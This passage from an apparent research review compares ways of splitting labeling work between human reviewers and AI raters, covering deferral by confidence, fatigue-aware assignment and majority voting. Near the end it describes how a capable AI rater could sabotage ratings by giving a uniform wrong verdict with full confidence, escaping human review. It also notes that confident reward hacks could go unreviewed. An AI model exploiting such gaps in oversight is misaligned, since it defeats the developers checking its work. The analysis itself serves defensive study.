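With 4,000 test prompts per dataset, chance could account for a difference of one or two points, so RLTHF's lead over the corrected human labels is modest.

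The label correction is a bigger problem for the claim. Nobody labeled anything new for the experiment. When the method selected a case for human labeling, it received the label already in the dataset, and Xu and colleagues had changed many of those labels beforehand. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, flipped the labels that conflicted with its predictions (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR), and treated the resulting labels as correct.

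After that, the reward model's predictions matched every label, so the "human" labels were in effect its own predictions. Another reward model can learn such labels more easily than people's inconsistent choices, which probably helps explain the high accuracy. The correction also required human labels for the entire dataset, which RLTHF is meant to avoid.

Xu and colleagues did this because human mistakes in these datasets are mixed in with the hard pairs that RLTHF selects, so using the original labels would have passed many of those mistakes on to later rounds. The corrected labels also produced better models than the originals, as the table shows. The researchers argue that reviewers with far fewer pairs to judge would make fewer mistakes, but they didn't test this with reviewers. Their experiment shows that a small share of labels from a very consistent source can recover most of the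 others, but it doesn't show how well the method works when the people labeling the hard pairs are unsure of their answers.

Selection also accounted for only part of the method's success. RLTHF counts each human label four times in training and leaves out AI labels close to the doubtful region. In a test that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy after five rounds was 87.7% on HH-RLHF and 83.7% on TL;DR. Without the extra weight and the filter, accuracy was about 76% on both, barely above the starting 75%, though people had labeled just as many pairs.

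RLTHF is also poorly suited to finding mistakes the AI rater makes consistently. If GPT-4o always preferred flattering answers, the reward model would learn the same preference and give those labels large positive gaps, so the method would keep them. As a safeguard, people check less than 0.1% of the pairs, drawn from the trusted end, which is at most 161 pairs in HH-RLHF. If 2% of the trusted labels were badly wrong, the sample would contain about three. That is enough to reveal a complete misunderstanding of the task, but finding a narrower flaw would take a larger random audit.

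### Sending cases to people, to a model or to nobody

RLTHF infers mistakes from a reward model's scores, but a system can also learn to predict them from past mistakes. *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) describes SANT, which trains one model to label cases and a second to predict when the first will be wrong. Each case an expert labels gives the second model another example of whether the first was right. To correct hard cases and also teach the labeling model, SANT multiplies the predicted chance of a mistake by a score for how much that model would learn from the case, and sends the cases with the highest products to experts.

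SANT's labels were better than those of the best competing method by an average of 0.50% for the sentiment of film reviews, 4.86% for missing links in a database of facts and 4.54% for tags on scientific papers. The evaluation focused on the model's labels, which improve partly because experts take the hardest cases. This helps only if the experts get those cases right. In the experiments they always did, because their answers came from existing datasets.

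*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) adds a third option, which is to drop a case altogether. Its method, PivotTrace, is for training models on math questions, where a human label is the correct answer. PivotTrace sorts questions by how uncertain the model seems:

- If the model seems very uncertain, a person supplies the answer. This happened for 29.3% of the questions.
- If it seems moderately uncertain, the model answers several times and trains on its own most common answer. This accounted for 28.6%.
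- If it seems confident, PivotTrace drops the question, because the model has little left to learn from it. This accounted for 42.1%.

PivotTrace estimates a model's uncertainty by counting the points in its written reasoning where it abandons one line of thought and starts another. The developer doesn't have to read the reasoning, because these points show up as peaks in the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly each word influences later ones. The method uses 100 questions with known answers to set the boundaries between the three groups. It places them where accuracy falls below 70% and below 30% as the number of changes of direction grows.

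A model with 4 billion parameters, trained this way, averaged 49.5% on six math tests. Training on the whole dataset with all its answers gave 49.2% and took 2.75 times as many steps to reach that level. Randomly choosing which questions to label and which to drop, with the same number in each group, gave 46.4%. Selecting questions by the entropy of the model's word choices, a common measure of uncertainty, gave only 47.6%, partly because the questions ranked as most uncertain were not the ones the model failed most often. The results of a rule that selects uncertain cases therefore depend heavily on how the developer measures uncertainty.

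Dropping questions the model can already answer makes sense when teaching it math, but it would be dangerous in safety review. A model that confidently takes a forbidden shortcut may rarely change direction, and then nobody would review that episode.

The Chinese AI company Skywork reversed the usual arrangement by having people label examples carefully and AI raters judge the doubtful cases. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people label a smaller set of comparisons under a strict protocol. Reviewers could use search engines and AI assistants, but they had to look up factual claims and have code run before making the final decision themselves. A reward model trained on AI labels then predicted these human labels. For each wrong prediction, the system retrieved up to eight similar pairs that nobody had checked. For correct predictions, it retrieved fewer pairs as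 the model's confidence rose, with four at 60% confidence and one at 90%.

AI raters labeled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labeled examples as a guide. After eight rounds, the system had about a million pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues then expanded the collection to 26 million pairs without further human work. The best resulting reward model beat all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks. Their tests of individual steps indicated that the human labels and the strict protocol both mattered.

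This arrangement lets one human judgment influence many similar cases, and reviewers have time to look things up. But if the AI raters apply the examples badly, no person sees the mistake. The benchmark results show that the method produces good reward models overall, but not whether people or AI raters would have been more accurate on the doubtful pairs.

### When cases that confuse the model also confuse people

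The evidence for these rules has a gap in common. When researchers tested whether selection helped, the "human" labels came from somewhere other than people reviewing the selected cases:

| Rule | Cases it selects for people | Source of the "human" labels in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano and colleagues | Reward models disagree | A program that knew the true score |
| Yang and colleagues | The reward margin is small | Another reward model |
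| Xu and colleagues | A reward model contradicts the AI label | Existing labels, corrected with a reward model |
| *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* | The labeling model would learn a lot or is likely to be wrong | Labels in existing datasets |
| *Smart Picks in the Dark* | The model changes direction often | Known answers to math questions |

These tests treat the supplied label as correct and assume that every label uses the same amount of the budget. *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* states the second assumption and measures its budget in cases. Preferences often have no correct label, as Liu, Wang and colleagues point out, so a disagreement may not involve a mistake.

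Both assumptions may overstate the value of having people review doubtful cases. The next table compares a doubtful case with a clearer one, using invented but plausible numbers and treating all errors as equally harmful.

| | Doubtful case | Clearer case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the existing label is wrong | 40% | 10% |
| Errors corrected per hour if reviewers are perfect and every case takes 5 minutes | 4.8 | 1.2 |
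| Wrong labels that real reviewers fix | 50% | 90% |
| Right labels that real reviewers spoil | 20% | 2% |
| Minutes that real reviewers need | 15 | 2 |
| Errors corrected per hour, minus new errors | 0.3 | 2.2 |

The doubtful case is four times as valuable as the clearer one under the usual assumptions, but the clearer case is almost seven times as valuable if reviewers make mistakes and need longer for hard cases.

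Reviewers probably struggle with the same cases as models do. Xu and colleagues found that human errors were concentrated in the cases their method would send to people. People also did badly on hard material in two studies described earlier, the three-minute reading task by Wen and colleagues and the long agent transcripts of LongRCA Bench.

Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with perfect labels supplied by a program. In the Atari game Q*bert, their method eventually came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning when it used the program's labels. With human labels it never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In most of the other games, human labels worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. The researchers allowed for some human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time,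 but they used the same rate for every pair of clips, which can't represent a game that is especially hard to judge.

Experiments by Christiano and colleagues also show that judging time depends on the case. Contractors took about three to five seconds to compare clips lasting one to two seconds. With very short clips, they spent most of the time working out what was happening. With longer ones, judging time grew roughly in line with clip length. Longer clips improved the reward model more per comparison but less per frame. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in line with length. Judging times vary much more for language model outputs, where one judgment can take from six seconds to more than an hour.

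Some cases that are hard for models are easy for people. A person can easily see that an answer ignored the question, even if a reward model trained on fluent text can't. A model may also be unsure about a fact that a reviewer can look up in a minute. These are the best cases to send to people, but the model's uncertainty score can't distinguish them from cases that are hard for everyone.

To tell them apart, a developer could take a few hundred cases of each kind, have experts make gold labels without a time limit, and then give the cases to ordinary reviewers under normal conditions. The developer could then estimate how often reviewers fix wrong labels, how often they spoil correct ones, and how long they take. If 80 of 200 doubtful cases had wrong labels and reviewers fixed half of those, the estimated fix rate would be 50%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough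 to distinguish cases where reviewers fix nearly every wrong label from cases where they do little better than guess.

### Predicting when the reviewer will do better

A field called learning to defer uses rules that take the reviewer's accuracy into account. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the ideal rule, which passes a case to an expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. Under this rule, the model should decide a case it has only a 60% chance of getting right if the expert's chance is 50%, but a case it has a 95% chance of getting right should go to the expert if the expert's chance is 98%.

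This is the bracketed part of the value-per-minute formula. It is positive, and review helps, when the expert is more likely to be right than the existing label. Learning to defer usually leaves out harm and minutes, so a developer with a limited budget would still have to add them.

To train such a system, the developer needs examples with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. The model learns to predict the correct answer, and an extra output learns to choose "defer" for the kinds of cases the expert gets right. This works well for x-rays with confirmed diagnoses. It is harder for preference data, which may have no correct answer, and for reward hacks, because a developer may have few confirmed examples.

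The usual version also assumes that an expert is equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues found nine people in an image-labeling dataset whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, though all nine had passed the attention checks. Their method adjusts the deferral rule over time, using the expert's recent answers once someone has checked them. It assigns more cases to the model when the expert's accuracy seems to be dropping.

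In simulations that followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators, the rule that accounted for time raised the combined accuracy of person and model by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a rule that ignored it. Mou and colleagues then replayed 200 answers from each annotator and found similar gains of 0.8 to 3.8 points, though the smallest could have been chance. The replay is better evidence than simulation alone because real people find some images harder than others, while the simulated annotators' accuracy depended only on time.

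Most of the benefit came from learning each annotator's usual pattern in advance. Without information about recent mistakes, the system lost at most 0.36 points. That information helped more when a simulated annotator's accuracy dropped at an unexpected time. In a separate test on chest x-rays, the method also did better than a rule that ignored time, but Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the decline over the day to make the methods easier to compare.

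Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use fatigue curves from psychology instead of a reviewer's recent record. Their system accounts for how many cases the person has already handled and aims for the highest accuracy within a limit on human work. It beat earlier methods on a benchmark that varied how quickly people tired, and also worked for simulated experts with fatigue patterns that were not in its training data. How well it would work in practice depends on whether real reviewers tire as the curves assume.

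Either approach can reduce human oversight at the wrong time. If a reviewer looking for reward hacks seems to be tiring, the system sends more episodes to an AI monitor, whose mistakes the reviewer was supposed to catch. The developer could instead give the reviewer a break or pass the cases to someone else. A system that stops sending cases to a tired reviewer also can't detect when they have recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending some anyway. They warn that employers could use the accuracy records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only to decide who gets a case.

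### Choosing a reviewer by tiredness and mood

When several reviewers are available, a system can choose the reviewer as well as the case. Mortágua's master's thesis at the University of Coimbra, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (2025), proposes choosing the reviewer for each case by past accuracy, current mood and tiredness. For every case, the system predicts how accurate each available reviewer would be and picks the one with the highest score. It gives extra weight to a reviewer's record on the labels that the model has trouble telling apart.

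Mortágua tested this with three groups of 30 simulated annotators, whose accuracy averaged about 75%. Accuracy changed by 6% for each point that an annotator's mood was above or below their own average on a ten-point scale. Fatigue set in after 50 labels within two consecutive work periods and grew by one level with every 20 labels after that. Mortágua found no measurements of how fatigue affects labeling, and so assumed that each level lowered accuracy by either 2% or 4% and ran the tests with both values.

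The simulated annotators gave about 37% more correct labels with the smaller effect, and about 42% more with the larger one, than when the system chose them by past accuracy alone. The models trained on these labels improved much less, by 2.5% and 3.7%. The system had information about how mood and fatigue affected the annotators, so its better results are unsurprising, as Mortágua acknowledges.

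Much of the gain may also have come from sharing out the work. Each simulated period had 204 cases. One highly accurate person who received them all would reach the eighth level of fatigue and lose 16% or 32% in accuracy. If the 30 annotators had shared the cases equally, each would have labeled about seven per period and nobody would have become tired. The thesis didn't test equal sharing, which would have given up the advantage of choosing the most accurate people but needed no information about anyone's mood.

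The assumed decline is also steeper than researchers have measured in some real reviewers. A simulated annotator would have lost at least 16% by the 200th label, whereas the English breast-screening experts showed no measurable change in cancer detection over as many as 200 consecutive cases. Labeling may well be different, but a developer would need to measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes over a session before using tiredness to assign cases.

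## Dividing cases between AI raters and people

The simplest way to divide cases between an AI rater and people is by the AI rater's confidence. The developer sets a threshold, keeps the AI's label wherever its confidence is higher, and sends the other cases to reviewers. This is a basic form of deferral, and its effect on accuracy is easy to work out:

combined accuracy = AI accuracy on all cases + share deferred × (reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases − AI accuracy on deferred cases)

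Suppose an AI rater defers 20% of cases to human reviewers and would have been right in 60% of those deferred cases. If the reviewers are right in 75% of them, combined accuracy rises by 3 percentage points (0.2 × 15). If they are right in only 55%, it falls by 1 point.

Sending people the cases below a confidence threshold helps only if two conditions hold. The AI's confidence has to track its accuracy, so that its mistakes are concentrated in those cases, and people have to rate those cases better than the AI does. When the AI is the better rater overall, the second condition is hard to meet without the first. If the AI's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the deferred cases would be a random sample, and the AI would outperform people on them as it does overall.

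### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested deferral on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini (then called Bard) gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority label as correct. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence, explain its reasoning and give a verdict.

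To measure confidence, the researchers sampled the AI rater 50 times on each sentence. They discarded badly formatted samples, which left about 33 on average, and took the most common verdict. Confidence was the share of the remaining samples that gave this verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 samples agree, confidence is 0.61. With only two possible verdicts, confidence can't fall below 0.5.

The human reviewers were 475 people from Prolific with no special training in fact-checking. They could search the web but had no help from the AI. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote without explaining the difference.) The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

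Jain and colleagues set the threshold at 0.62, which sent 280 sentences to people and raised combined accuracy to 89.3%. The table reconstructs the 89.3% figure. The percentages in its bottom two rows come from the study, and the top row was calculated by subtraction.

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | Reviewers right (majority vote) | Right with deferral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92.4%) | 1,346 (82.2%) | 1,513 |
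| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) | 200 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

Both conditions held. The AI did 32 points worse on the deferred sentences than on the others, while the reviewers did only 11 points worse. If the researchers had sent people 280 sentences chosen at random, accuracy would have fallen by about one point.

Deferral also reduced the work. At the study's rate of about 25 judgments an hour and average of 5.5 judgments per sentence, reviewing the 280 sentences takes about 61 hours, compared with about 420 for all 1,918.

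The gain is small, at about 30 sentences. Of the 205 sentences still wrong after deferral, the AI was confident about 125, so no reviewer would have seen them. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably makes the gain look a little larger than it is. Other thresholds below 0.74 also produced gains, so the improvement doesn't depend on the exact threshold they chose.

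### Giving reviewers help from the AI

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the deferred sentences. This could easily have backfired, since the AI was worse than people on these sentences. They divided reviewers into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, with warnings that it could be misleading.

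The table compares three of the groups using averages for individual reviewers, which are lower than majority-vote figures would be. The 45% doesn't appear in the study's text, but it follows from the other figures.

| What reviewers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
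| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Reviewers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed the AI whether it was right or wrong, so the benefit and the harm nearly canceled out. Search results and quotes helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Perhaps people could still find the right answer in search results that had led the AI to a wrong one.

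Search results without the selected quotes made little difference (68.7%), as did a debate format in which people saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't (64.9%). The debate didn't mislead people, but it had twice as much text as the next longest format, and many people may have ignored it.

Of the nine forms of help the researchers compared with working alone, only search results with quotes did better by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.023). But even if none of the nine had any effect, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one would differ this much.

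Bonus pay didn't stop reviewers from relying too much on the AI. In a separate test, reviewers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among reviewers without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences the AI had gotten wrong, but overall accuracy barely changed. Reviewers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes.

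To get enough ratings for majority votes, Jain and colleagues repeated the test of search results and quotes with 264 people. The majority was right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, and combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

Other research has found the same mixture of benefit and over-reliance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. It also describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms. Research cited in *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) found that annotators who saw an AI's labels felt more confident but didn't work faster.

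AI verdicts don't always have this effect. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI recommendations on people checking the legal requirements for default judgments, which courts can enter against a party that doesn't respond to a lawsuit. On most requirements, people with the recommendations did better than either people alone or the AI alone. They caught most of the wrong recommendations but accepted some. Reviewers may notice mistakes more easily when each recommendation concerns a specific requirement they can check.

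### When reviewers improved

In a later round, Jain and colleagues had people from the same pool rate all 1,918 sentences again. Individual unassisted reviewers were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and their majority vote was right 85.8% of the time. The AI was still more accurate, at 87.7%, but deferring the same 280 sentences raised combined accuracy to 90.3%. The human ratings were new, so this is further evidence that deferral works on these sentences.

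Showing reviewers the AI's search results and quotes no longer helped much, raising combined accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 90.5%. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the deferred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Jain and colleagues conclude that reviewers had improved with practice and outgrown the help. That is plausible, but several other things could have contributed:

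- **More time per sentence.** Reviewers averaged 13 ratings an hour in the later round, compared with 25 in the first. Part of this difference comes from the AI help, which slowed people down and which three of the four later groups received. The paper doesn't give a separate speed for the unassisted group.
- **Familiar sentences.** The researchers reused the sentences, so some people may have recognized ones they had already researched.
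- **A different mix of people.** If weaker reviewers were more likely to leave the pool, average accuracy would have risen even if nobody improved.
- **Overlap between groups.** People could join several groups in the later round. Someone rating a sentence without help might already have seen the AI's evidence for it, which would make the help look less useful than it was.

The 91.3% result has similar problems. It came from a test open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% it was compared with came from the first round, so some of the two-point difference may be due to experience rather than the quotes. A cleaner test would use new sentences and randomly assign both new and experienced reviewers to work with or without help.

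### Newer tests of the two conditions

Rishub Jain, joint first author of the DeepMind study, later led two broader follow-ups, and both found much less benefit from deferral. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about facts, long documents, difficult academic subjects and deception. The model answered 68.9% of questions correctly, while the majority vote of human reviewers was correct on 49.9%. Deferral raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 69.3%.

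Neither condition held well. The model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, and unaided people scored lower than the model even on the questions where it was least confident (28.4% against 37.7%). Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their score on those questions to 38.3%. Most of that gain came from questions where the model's suggestion was right.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested people and AI on 3,957 AI oversight questions, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is being deceptive. They chose tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes. The majority vote of unaided reviewers was right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so a system that picked the right answer whenever either gave it would score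 78.0%.

No real system could get all of that gain, because some of those correct human answers are lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, coin flips would be right on half of the AI's mistakes. A perfect selector choosing between coin flips and the answers of an AI that is right 65.3% of the time would therefore reach about 83%, even though coin flips contain no information about the questions. Some questions in the study had more than two possible answers, so people's guesses would succeed less often, but the 78.0% still overstates how much people's knowledge could improve on the AI's accuracy.

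Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. Even when they used the test results to pick the best deferral rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

People with AI help were also less useful as a check on the AI. On questions Sonnet got wrong, unaided reviewers were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for reviewers who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. On detailed plans that really were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with AI help. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't prove the help caused these drops. Reviewers who saw the candidate answers did better on questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy differed from that of unaided reviewers by less than one point, and a developer that measured only overall accuracy could miss such a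 problem.

Either condition can also fail by itself. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), a model labeling text for empathy gave 78% of items a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38% of those labels were right. A developer who accepted labels at that threshold would have kept thousands of wrong ones in a large dataset. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), the AI left few mistakes for people to fix. Experts reviewed the 40 items on which the model was least confident and agreed with it on 35, leaving at most five to correct.

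People may find it harder to add accuracy as AI improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyzes mathematically when a person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. The AI has to be good enough to help, but not so good that the person's misuse of its advice outweighs what they contribute. This range of AI ability narrows as the person and the AI rely on more of the same information. A fact-checker who reads the same web pages as the AI therefore has less to add than one with relevant experience.

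### AI against expert reviewers

The people in both follow-ups were mostly online workers, and experts may keep an advantage for longer. Scientific peer review can test this, because reviewers know the field and write detailed criticism. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 reviews that experts had written for a paid Harvard service. The experts read each of 124 draft papers in full and wrote at least a page and a half of advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

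*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) compared human peer reviews with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same papers. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged the pairs without knowing which review was which and preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The rate of incorrect claims in the AI reviews was about a third of the rate in the human reviews. The AI reviews kept their advantage when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style.

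In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) objects that nearly all the papers were quantitative and that the editors may not have been experts in each paper's subject. An editor outside the field could miss a valuable technical point in a less polished review. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the advice led to better papers. Still, 26 of 30 is a large margin, and the lower rate of incorrect claims suggests that the AI reviews weren't just better written.

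The study measured which review was better, but deferral and other ways of combining people with AI depend on whether the weaker reviewer notices anything the stronger one misses. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

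But a single AI reviewer raised only 27.1% of the points in a given human review, about the same share as another human reviewer (25.8%). The AI reviewers were limited to five points per paper and averaged 4.2, while people averaged 8.8, so a longer AI review might have covered more. Different AI reviewers also overlapped with one another far more than people did (21% compared with 3%). A developer that already uses one AI reviewer may therefore learn more new things from a person than from a second AI, even if the second AI is better on average.

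Reviewers in AI training usually choose a label, though, and can't add extra points to it. When a person and an AI disagree about whether an episode contains a reward hack, the developer still has to decide which is right.

### Reasons for keeping people involved

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI raters become more accurate overall, because people will probably keep some knowledge and skills that AI lacks. People and AI also have different weaknesses, so a model that learns to fool one may not fool the other. Shi and colleagues found some evidence of this difference. Mistakes by people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, though random human errors would also lower the correlation.

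However, both follow-ups show how hard it is to find the cases where people judge better than AI raters. Training can also exploit people's weaknesses. In the time-limited experiment by Wen and colleagues, reinforcement learning led reviewers to approve more wrong answers. A developer who wants raters with different weaknesses could also try several AI raters built in different ways, which would cost far less than hiring people.

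Another reason concerns values. Jain and colleagues point out that people are right about their own preferences by definition, and that these preferences change. An AI can't be relied on to work out what people want in an entirely new situation without asking them. But a paid reviewer is usually judging what someone else would want, and has no special authority about that. An AI trained on many people's choices might predict the typical user's preference better than any one reviewer. Reviewers can also contradict themselves, as in the repeated ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined. So the argument is a good reason to keep asking a wide range of people what they want, especially about new situations, but a much weaker reason to send a reviewer every case on which an AI rater is unsure.

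Jain and colleagues also worry that a sufficiently capable AI rater might sabotage the ratings. People have much more experience of deciding which humans to trust and guarding against those who abuse that trust. But people may not be able to spot sabotage by a system more capable than they are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's own safety plan, which uses AI to help people oversee sufficiently powerful systems.

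Deferral by confidence gives little protection against sabotage. If an AI rater deliberately gave the same wrong verdict in all 50 samples, its confidence would be 1 and no person would see the case. To guard against this, the developer would have to send people some of the cases the AI was sure about. In the DeepMind study, though, the AI was right on 92% of the sentences it was sure about and the reviewers on about 82%, so most of the disagreements would have been the reviewers' mistakes.

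## Many cases briefly or few cases thoroughly

A developer that has decided who judges which cases still has to decide how much attention each case gets. Three quantities share the budget:

reviewer hours = cases × reviewers per case × minutes per judgment ÷ 60

With 400 hours of reviewer time and judgments that take 2.4 minutes, a team can have one person check each of 10,000 sentences, or three people check each of 3,333. It can also have one person spend 7.2 minutes on each of 3,333. The last two plans take the same total time and cover the same number of sentences, but they prevent different mistakes. Extra reviewers correct slips that one person makes and others don't, while extra minutes help a reviewer who could have found the answer but ran out of time.

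### What extra votes add

Suppose three reviewers judge a true-or-false question, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. That can happen in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p), so

P(majority of three is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each reviewer is right 75% of the time, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of five 90%. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) gives the general formula, which shows how much the benefit depends on the reviewers' accuracy. At 90% individual accuracy, three votes reach 97% and five reach 99%, so the last two votes add little. At 40%, voting lowers accuracy to 35% with three votes and 32% with five.

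In practice, majority voting improves accuracy less than the formula predicts. In the DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, taking the majority of about 5.5 votes raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, which is lower than three independent reviewers should have achieved.

Uneven difficulty and shared errors can both explain the gap. The table shows three invented sets of sentences. In each, a single reviewer is right 75% of the time on average.

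| Sentences | Three votes | Five votes | Unlimited votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers are right 75% of the time on every sentence | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| Half are easy (95%) and half are hard (55%) | 78% | 80% | 100% |
| Most are fairly easy (85%), but one in five is misleading (35%) | 81% | 83% | 80% |

In the second set, extra votes hardly help on the easy sentences and the hard ones are close to coin flips, so five votes add only five points. In the third, accuracy peaks at about 83% with seven to nine votes and then declines, because a large enough crowd gets every misleading sentence wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases on which a voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Either pattern could produce numbers like DeepMind's.

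A standard formula from survey statistics expresses shared errors as a loss of votes:

effective votes = votes ÷ (1 + (votes − 1) × correlation between errors)

If the correlation between raters' votes is 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten independent ones. AI raters' votes are much more strongly correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel was right on 77.7% and the best member on 84.2%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

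Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. On items that divide people almost evenly, models that all side with the minority count as sharing a mistake, which may overstate how often models make the same errors. Kohli's figures for people on the same datasets were higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Still, a developer can't assume that adding AI votes is a cheap way to get more depth.

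Differences in skill also weaken the case for voting. A majority vote among three reviewers who are right 65%, 75% and 85% of the time is right 84.9% of the time, according to a formula that Sheng and colleagues derive. The best reviewer working alone would be right about as often, in a third of the hours.

### Labels for training

Random mistakes in training labels largely average out across similar cases, so a developer doesn't need several reviewers to vote on every case. The developer still has to decide whether the next label should go to a new case or to one that already has a label.

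Sheng and colleagues, who knew of no earlier systematic study of the question, tested whether it is better to relabel existing cases or label new ones. They took 12 datasets with known answers, simulated labels that had a fixed chance of being right, and trained decision trees on them. On a dataset about mushrooms, relabeling helped more than adding new cases when labels were right 60% of the time and there were 100 cases to start from. Adding new cases helped more when labels were right 80% of the time and there were 50 starting cases. The cost of a case matters too. When getting a new case cost three times as much as a label, and labels were right 60% of the time, five labels per case gave better results than one on 11 datasets and equally good results on the other.

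Repeated labels also help a developer spot poor reviewers, but Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, found a way to do this with one label per case. They train a model on everyone's labels and then check how often each worker agrees with it, since a careful worker will agree more often than one who guesses. They then retrain the model, giving more weight to the better workers' labels. Khetan and colleagues prove that labeling many cases once is better than labeling fewer cases repeatedly when the workers' accuracy is above a threshold. Experiments on two image collections, one with real crowdsourced labels, supported this where new images cost nothing.

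*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which its developers trained to be engaging. In a test on preference data, three annotators judged each pair of replies, and the team trained reward models on different selections of those labels. The table gives the results for a reward model that compares two replies directly.

| Training labels | Accuracy on pairs where all three agreed | Accuracy against one random label per pair |
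| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.1% | 59.1% |
| Only pairs where all three agreed | 72.9% | 60.6% |
| All labels, including conflicting ones | 72.1% | 61.5% |
| One random label per pair | 72.5% | 60.7% |

One random label per pair worked almost as well as unanimous labels, at a third of the labeling cost. The experiment kept the pool of pairs fixed, so it didn't test spending the savings on more pairs, which would presumably have favored single labels further. But judging which reply is more engaging is a matter of taste, and the developers caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

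More cases don't help if their labels are poor or if they teach the model nothing new. In Skywork's project, Liu, Zeng and colleagues added 12 million preference pairs to a small starting set without checking them, and the reward model barely improved. Pairs they had curated produced steady gains. The 12 million came from existing collections, so the result is evidence against indiscriminate collection more than against brief human review.

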